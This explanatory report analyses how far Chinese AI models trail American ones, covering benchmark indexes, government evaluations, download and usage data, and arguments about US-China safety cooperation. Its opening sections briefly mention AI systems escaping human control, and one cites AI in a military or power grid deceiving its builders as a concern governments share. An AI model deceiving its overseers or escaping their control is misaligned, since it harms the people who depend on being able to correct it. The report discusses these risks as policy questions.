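# Whether Western countries can keep their AI lead over China, and what that means for safety cooperation

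## What is the question, and what does it assume?

The United States and China are rivals in AI and build nearly all of the world's most capable models. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) attributes most of the world's progress in AI to the two countries. American models have mostly been better, and people who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about what follows. These dangers include terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. Some want Western governments, companies and scientists to work on them with Chinese counterparts, through official talks, exchanges of information, joint research or formal agreements. This work is called safety engagement. Others think it matters little, because the West (the United States and its allies in Europe, North America and the Pacific) will stay well ahead in AI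 whatever China does.

Laid out in steps, the sceptics' argument is:

1. The West will stay well ahead of China in AI.
2. A country that is well behind cannot build the AI systems that could do catastrophic harm.
3. The main thing the West could gain from safety engagement is safer Chinese systems.
4. So safety engagement with China gains little.

There is no agreement on how large a lead counts as "well ahead". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to a late-2026 explainer by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In 2023, experts were still speaking of years. A six-month gap and a six-year gap would support very different conclusions about what China can build. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that cooperation is useful only for making Chinese systems safer. A Chinese commitment to slow down, for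 instance, might let American companies slow down too, which would be worth having even if China's own models were harmless.

The usual reply is that, even with Western countries in the lead, China and other autocratic states (states whose rulers do not answer to free elections or independent courts) already have enough technology for sophisticated and dangerous uses, or soon will.

### Early versions of the argument and the reply

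Both positions predate ChatGPT, though their parts tend to appear in separate publications. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, first published in 2018, urged readers to become China specialists, partly because China was probably the most important country for transformative AI after the US and the UK. The UK counted only because DeepMind had its headquarters in London. A follow-up, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, estimated that about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on China–Western coordination on AI as of 2021. It compared AI safety to a public good, which each country has reason to undersupply because everyone benefits from it. One of its conditions for the work to matter was that coordination problems must be solvable "but not solved by default". A secure Western lead would be one way for them to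 be solved by default, although the follow-up did not mention it. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, the version updated for 2026, keeps the condition unchanged.

The claim that the lead would last had serious academic support. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, thought the conventional wisdom exaggerated China's prowess. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told a Senate committee that the American lead "should endure". He argued that if China was not about to race ahead, the United States had room for sensible regulation at home, but he did not argue against talking to Beijing.

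Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made an early and forceful version of the reply in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote that superiority is not the same as security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads soon after its invention to states whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded. He concluded that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own systems, through agreed reporting, shared controls, norms and treaties. His argument was about military technology in general, so it did not depend on how good Chinese AI was in 2018.

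A third position uses the lead to opposite effect, arguing that it is too fragile for America to slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Someone who holds this view and also dismisses safety engagement has to assume the lead is secure enough to keep China harmless. The two beliefs are compatible if the lead lasts only as long as American companies move as fast as they can, but a lead like that is much less comfortable to rely on.

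### Relative position and absolute capability

Most of the disagreement arises because people use "behind" to describe both relative position, which is how a country compares with others, and absolute capability, which is what its systems can do.

If Chinese models trail American ones by a constant number of months, they will acquire each dangerous skill that many months after American models do. A constant lead therefore only delays when China gets these skills. To keep China below a fixed danger level for good, the gap would have to grow by a month every month, which means Chinese progress would have to stop. 80,000 Hours puts the current gap at about six months and concludes that people should expect any worries they have about the best American model today to apply to a Chinese model about that much later.

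Which country leads in AI still matters for some dangers. An AI system that finds holes in software is less useful to an attacker if defenders have already used a better system to patch them, and military advantage is, almost by definition, relative to a rival. A lead seems to offer less protection against AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, because the pathogen is just as deadly if the US has a better model, though better models might eventually produce better vaccines. Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes a similar point that governments share some interests whichever country trained the model, since none wants a terrorist to have such help or an AI system in its own military or power grid to deceive the people who built it.

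A government also does not need frontier AI to repress its own people. CNAS (2023) described Beijing's use of AI tools against the Uyghur people in Xinjiang as already a catastrophe, while Ding still placed Chinese language models years behind.

The sceptics' stronger argument is that if the leader reaches each new danger first, the first system capable of a new kind of disaster will probably be American. What American companies do with it in the first few months could then matter more than any agreement with Beijing. This is a good argument for putting safety at American companies first. It gives less reason to ignore China, since a Chinese developer may face the same danger a few months later.

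### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To build one, developers buy or rent very large numbers of specialised chips, which supply the computing power, or compute, for training, testing and running models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

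The next stage is pre-training. The model begins as a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It repeatedly predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use.

In post-training, developers make a model useful by training it further on examples of good answers, on human judgements of its replies, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming, which it learns to solve by trial and error. They can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training the model on the outputs of a stronger one.

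Deployment, the last step, also uses compute, because every answer takes processing time. Most leading American companies keep their weights private and sell access. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes. So a government with no AI industry can still run its own copy of a capable model if it has the hardware.

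A follower can copy some of these ingredients more easily than others. Because researchers publish so much and share their tools, CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* judged that better algorithms were unlikely to give either country a lasting advantage. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so they are the natural target for export controls, government rules that restrict sales of advanced chips, memory and chip-making machines to China.

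The main American developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI. China has large technology companies such as Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It also has start-ups, notably DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu. Europe's best-known independent developer is Mistral AI in Paris. DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it.

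In AI models, "the West's lead" is an American lead. The allies matter more further down the supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, and that the West can therefore keep its edge only by acting as a coalition.

### What "outcompete" can mean

When people say the West will outcompete China, they may mean that it will have better models, more compute or wider use of AI. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar division and attributes a "fast follow" plan to Beijing. Under this plan, China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Meanwhile, it would accept some lag in compute, and therefore in models, and make the most of applications, where China is most likely to dominate, according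 to the post.

The West is further ahead in compute than in models. Sacks has said the lead grows "as you go deeper into the stack", meaning from models down to chips and factories, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He put TSMC several years ahead of SMIC, its Chinese equivalent. This comparison counts a Taiwanese company as Western, so part of the lead depends on an island close to the Chinese coast.

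Observers do not even agree on who is ahead in the wider use of AI. Ding separated innovation, being first with a breakthrough, from diffusion, spreading it through the economy. He sorted the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, into these two groups. China's average rank was close to that of the United States on innovation (13.8 against 11.9) but well behind on diffusion (47.2 against 26.9). By contrast, the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deployment, citing its use of AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding's data predate the chatbot boom and cover technology in general, which may explain some of the difference.

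The sceptics' argument depends most on "lead" in the sense of model quality, because that determines which new dangers are possible. Compute affects how good the next models will be and how many copies a country can run at once. Wide use strengthens the economy but also creates more places where a faulty system can do damage, so a country could trail on models and still have more to lose from an accident.

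### From the 2017 plan to DeepSeek-R1

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan. According to China Leadership Monitor, the plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth about $150 billion. Many Western readers concluded that their countries now had to catch up with China. Chinese strategists at the time thought China was behind, because the Obama administration had issued three white papers on AI in 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*.

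In *US Export Controls Are No Guarantee Against China's AI Advances* (2019), published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro said that the American lead was shrinking and that nobody really expected the United States to come out on top. The same month, CNAS (2019) argued that falling behind was less dangerous than the belief in a race, which could push every country into deploying unsafe systems.

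In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to AI hardware. The new rules required a licence to export advanced chips to any user based in China, as the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Race* notes. The United States imposed the rules alone but applied them beyond its borders, which drew in Japan and the Netherlands, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The rules' declared purpose was to protect an American advantage in AI, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

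For a while the lead looked secure. In September 2023 Ding told the senators that China trailed by "years, not months" in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He blamed censorship, a shortage of good Chinese-language data, dependence on foreign breakthroughs, and chips. Of the Chinese models he and a colleague examined, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones. Within a year, ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024) reported that Chinese language models were closing the gap.

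In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company little known outside the field, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. The company claimed that R1 cost about $6 million to train, when American developers were spending tens of millions. 80,000 Hours recounts that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a single day and that the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* cites one institute's finding that R1 caught up with the most advanced American model in February 2025.

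The announcements that China had caught up were premature, since American companies soon pulled ahead again. But the lead that Ding had put at "years" had lasted about sixteen months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that any strategy built on an American advantage needs an accurate, current measure of that advantage. Its list of what to track includes Chinese chip production, smuggling, the effects of regulation, and how each side's models score on standard tests and on longer practical tasks.

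## How far behind are China's best models?

In mid-2026 China's best models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones in general ability. Estimates vary because evaluators use different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. They also depend on when they are made, since the gap shrinks abruptly whenever a strong Chinese model comes out.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. A day after the announcement, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which noted that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But on a broader measure of ability, Kimi K3 was only about as good as the best American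 models of February and March.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

Averaging benchmark results would not work for long. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set. Old tests become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, and the newest are too hard for older models. The ECI avoids this problem by using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

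The theory gives each model a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. In the standard form of the theory, the score to expect is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half. Well above that point the score flattens out near 100%, and well below it the score flattens out near zero. As an illustration, take two models with capabilities of 157 and 162, roughly the ECI scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and three imaginary benchmarks with a slope of 0.2:

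| Benchmark's difficulty | Model at 157 | Model at 162 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 150 | 80% | 92% |
| 165 | 17% | 35% |

The models are five points apart in every row, but they look identical on the easy test, while the better model scores twice as high on the hard one. People can usually find a benchmark to support the claim that China has caught up or the claim that it is far behind.

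Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores the models have achieved. A model does not have to take every test, because other models that took more than one test link those tests together. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch resamples the scores and repeats the fit hundreds of times.

The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. At that rate, five points represent a little over four months of progress at the frontier.

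The index gives each model a single number, so a model that is superb at programming and mediocre at mathematics gets a middling score, which hides both facts.

### Seven months on average

Epoch AI measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and calculating how long ago the best American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal and repeats the calculation for every day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

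The fourteen-month gap came in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4 of March 2023. By this measure, Ding's September 2023 estimate of "years, not months" was too pessimistic about China, which matched GPT-4 about eight months later. American models were slightly better than GPT-4 by then, but not years ahead.

In more recent scores, from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI rates Kimi K3 at 157.3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it was released. By 1 September, the two OpenAI models were six to seven months old, and no later Chinese model in the table had beaten Kimi K3.

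The gap grows by a day every day until a strong new Chinese model cuts it by weeks or months. An estimate made in the week of a Chinese release therefore measures the gap at its smallest. Epoch's average of seven months avoids this problem because it includes all the days between releases.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, the model would be slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, and at the top it would be clearly better than GPT-5.4 Pro. If the American scores were exact, the gap could be anywhere from three to seven months.

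Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This is roughly a comparison of China with America, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch generously counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled fits. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was eight points under either rule.

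An even newer figure may cover only cyber skills. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late 2026, reported that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The same numbers appear in Alexander Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a separate index of cyber skills. If the article was citing this analysis, the figure is not an estimate of the general gap, though it would be in line with one.

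### What American government testers found

In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reported that it was also the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

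CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. One of them, PortBench, is a private test that CAISI built, which makes it hard for developers to train for. Models have to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

CAISI then used item response theory to combine the results, as Epoch does, but on a different scale, where a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

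CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so an outside check is useful. On Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. This closely matches CAISI's assessment of the model.

However, they agree about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wasn't China's best model. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, released the same month, score 151.0 and 150.9 on the ECI. The eight-month figure therefore probably overstates China's distance from the frontier by a month or more.

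CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a smaller gap for a newer model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would have meant a lag of one or two months. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, released in February.

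The individual results show where the gap is. These are success rates in per cent from CAISI's report:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
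| SMT 2025 (public, school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

On the mathematics test, all the models score close to the maximum, and GLM-5.2 is nominally ahead of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not available to the general public. On PortBench, the American models score almost twice as high as the Chinese ones, partly because the test is harder, as in the imaginary example above. But SWE-bench Verified also tests software skills, and the Chinese models are only a few points behind GPT-5.5 on it.

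Familiarity with public tests may explain some of this. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. His analysis came out before GLM-5.2.

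American companies are also tempted to tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning as standard in much of the industry and reports that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Tveit Ihle's comparison suggests that Chinese scores gain more from such tuning. If he is right, estimates based on mostly public benchmarks, including the ECI, understate China's lag, perhaps by several months.

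CAISI has not published an overall estimate for Kimi K3. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only the model's cyber skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cyber skills.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

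Soon after Kimi K3's release, the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that the model was about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on one index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on another.

The smaller number comes from the Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models by the firm Artificial Analysis. The day after Kimi K3 was released, it ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and 49 days after it released Opus 4.8. That implies a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, and scaling01 used the models' scores to estimate a point within that range.

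The larger number comes from applying the same method to the ECI. Epoch hadn't yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a provisional score of 155.5 from the available benchmark results. Epoch later published a score of 157.3, which is still between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months doesn't change.

The indexes disagree because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis chooses its benchmarks and their weights by hand. According to scaling01, 58% of the total comes from tests of short programming problems and of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Kimi K3 is very good at these but much weaker at research-level mathematics. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The ECI gives more weight to such results because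 it adjusts for how hard each test is.

scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. A company choosing a programming assistant could reasonably trust it more than the ECI. For judging whether Chinese models can do whatever the best American models can do, the ECI is the better guide, although neither index is a direct measure of danger.

Moonshot's own announcement was more flattering than either. It listed 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found no tests of long documents, serious mathematics, or cyber, biological or chemical skills. The list is decent evidence that Kimi K3 can program about as well as the best American models, but it can't show that Kimi K3 is better overall. Fable 5 won most of the time,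 even on tests Moonshot chose.

### Looking backward and looking forward

All the gaps so far are backward-looking, in that they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the follower is five points behind and the leader gains 14 points a year. The leader was at the follower's current level 5/14 of a year ago, so the backward-looking gap is just over four months. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, which is six months if the follower gains 10 points a year and three months if it gains 20.

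The forward-looking gap matters more for estimating how long the United States will be alone with a dangerous new capability, but it is harder to know because it is a forecast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the same day Z.ai released GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 was about as good as GPT-5 Pro, which was then exactly six months old, so China was about six months behind on the backward-looking measure. scaling01 used a trend line to forecast that China would reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, eleven months after the announcement.

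For older models there is no need to forecast, since Chinese developers have already caught up with them. The waiting times below follow from Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model with a higher ECI | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
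| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | none by 1 September | more than 5.9 |

In some of these cases, one model overtook the other by less than a point, which is well inside the margin of error, so the waits could easily be off by a month or two. Still, they were all between five and ten months, so the eleven months that scaling01's trend gives for Mythos Preview looks long. It could still be right, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, but the trend used the provisional score for Kimi K3, and Epoch's higher score would shorten the wait.

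### Why percentages mislead

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and between 10% and 15% in the previous twelve months. Also for June, Hindustan Times reported that Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's scale, while a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 was about four months old.

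Neither percentage can be converted into time or ability without further information, so the 94% figure for June doesn't mean Chinese models were 94% as useful or as dangerous as American ones. On one test of long programming tasks, Exame noted, GLM-5.2 scored 13, half of Opus 4.8's 26. On a test of command-line work, it scored 81 against 85.

Scores with a ceiling cause a related problem. A leader near 100% has little room to improve, so a follower's score closes in on it even if the difference in ability stays the same. The ECI has no ceiling, but percentage gaps between ECI scores are still meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Kimi K3's 157.3 is about 3% below Fable 5's 162.5. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 8%, even though the models hadn't changed.

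Index publishers also change their methods. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5, which scored 63. Later that year, Tom's Hardware reported an 18-point gap, with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

China probably did not fall six times as far behind in a few months. The newer Kimi model scores 13 points lower than the older one did, so the scale must have changed. Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also credits a real jump by the American companies, but it is impossible to tell from the two sets of scores how much each factor contributed to the change.

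A claim about the gap is only useful if it includes the model, the date and the test. The best available unit is months on an index that adjusts for difficulty, and even these figures need a margin of error of about two months in either direction.

### Models that the public cannot use

Public comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI says this is one reason its estimates may be too low.

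Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Epoch has no score for it, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures and estimated a score of 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The best publicly available model in February was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.

Kimi K3 reached 157 in July. American companies first publicly exceeded that score with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. If the February version of Mythos Preview was as good as the later one, they had done so privately nine days earlier. Counting unreleased models would then lengthen the backward-looking gap by only nine days, but it would lengthen the forward-looking gap by the six weeks during which Anthropic had Mythos Preview and had told nobody outside the company.

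scaling01 thinks the hidden part of the lead is larger than this. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back still better models in July because the legal position of releasing systems with strong cyber and biological skills was uncertain. American companies also test their models for safety more thoroughly, which might add another month. These are guesses about private matters, although plausible ones.

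Some evidence points the other way. CAISI did test Mythos Preview, and on PortBench it scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. Its advantage was much clearer in developing cyber attacks. Chinese companies also hold models back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of the risk of cyber attacks. Outsiders know less about Chinese companies' private models than about American ones, so it would be a mistake to count only the American ones.

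### Where Europe stands

None of this lead belongs to Europe. The highest-scoring European model in Epoch AI's September table is Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026:

| Model | Developer's country | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 162.5 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 157.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | 156.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | China | 155.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 152.0 |
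| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 142.5 |

Mistral's model is about level with OpenAI's o1, which came out sixteen months earlier. Alibaba had released a better model nine months before Mistral's. So on this index, Europe's best model is further behind China's than China's is behind the best American one.

Epoch AI's 2025 data list Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and the lab's Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025. But Google owns DeepMind, so the British government has no obvious way to keep the lab's models available if the US government objects.

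This is a practical concern for America's allies. Hindustan Times reported that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and that Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone. European users could then choose between older American models, much weaker European ones, and open-weight Chinese ones.

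## Is China ahead in using AI?

A lag of a few months hardly matters to users who don't need the best model. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing, unlike Washington, recognises that the country with the most powerful model may not be the dominant AI power. Beijing therefore favours systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export.

China is ahead on some measures of use. Developers download its open-weight models more than any other country's, and Chinese models handle most of the traffic on one popular AI marketplace. But American companies have far more users outside China and seem to earn most of the money. Factories, where adoption might matter most, have many plans for using AI but few measured results.

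### Downloads

Developers share open-weight models mainly on the website Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. European models had 163 million. Developers also adapt open models by training them further for their own purposes. In February 2026, 70% of new adaptations started from a Chinese model.

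Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of all downloads of Chinese models, and the small ones were the most popular. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all the downloads in the report, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Among large models, the American GPT-OSS 120B, from OpenAI, and Nemotron 3 Super, from Nvidia, had 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for their size, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

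Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge this but find the same trend in the other data on use.

China has the largest share of model downloads in all three counts here, but the size of that share depends heavily on which models and months each one includes. *The ATOM Report* puts it at about 56%, and Hugging Face (2026) puts it at 41% over the past year. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford estimate of 17.1% for the year to August 2025, narrowly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. About half of Hugging Face's downloads are of models whose developers' country is unclear, which may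 explain some of the differences.

### Tokens and prices

Data from OpenRouter come closer to showing which models people run. OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models and records how many tokens each one handles. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites an OpenRouter study in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. In July 2026 Chinese models had more than 60%, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek survey that El Financiero carried in Spanish. Lambert and Brand's figure of 72.7% for January 2026 is not directly comparable, because it covers only the ten most popular open models and leaves out closed ones such as Claude.

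OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls OpenRouter's rankings "kinda misleading" because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and those tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's data. The developers who do appear are probably those most inclined to shop around for a low price.

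Token counts are also a poor guide to which model a customer prefers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that runs other companies' routine work with AI agents, moved most of its own work to a model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, so most of its tokens probably now come from a Chinese model. Its monthly AI bill fell from $1 million to $100,000. But it still uses Anthropic's models for work that has to happen in real time, and its founder told Businessweek that he would simply use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

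Larger companies have made similar choices. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) also describes companies beginning to consider suppliers outside the US.

Price is the main attraction of Chinese models. Businessweek asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop, and most of the shops worked perfectly. Building the shop cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. But it cost only $4.35 with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, so China's price advantage is larger over America's best models than over its cheap ones. For a customer whose tasks are this easy, Osaji is right that the frontier hardly matters.

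### Ordinary users

Outside China, the public mostly uses American products. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites a RAND finding that American models received 93% of worldwide visits to the leading American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025. The paper also gives figures from AICPB, a Chinese firm that ranks AI products. These are visits in millions for December 2025:

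| Type of product | Top American product | Top Chinese product |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT: 5,700 | DeepSeek: 451 |
| Search engine | New Bing: 1,330 | Nano AI Super Search: 279 |
| Coding assistant | GitHub Copilot: 304 | Comate: 1.9 |
| Video generator | Sora: 35 | Kling: 14 |
| Image generator | SeaArt: 26 | Jimeng: 12 |
| Agent | GenSpark: 14 | Nano AI: 189 |

Visit counts probably miss a lot of AI use inside other products, and they may miss more of it in China. Tencent, for example, has built an AI agent into WeChat, the country's main messaging app (Los Angeles Times, *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed*, 2026).

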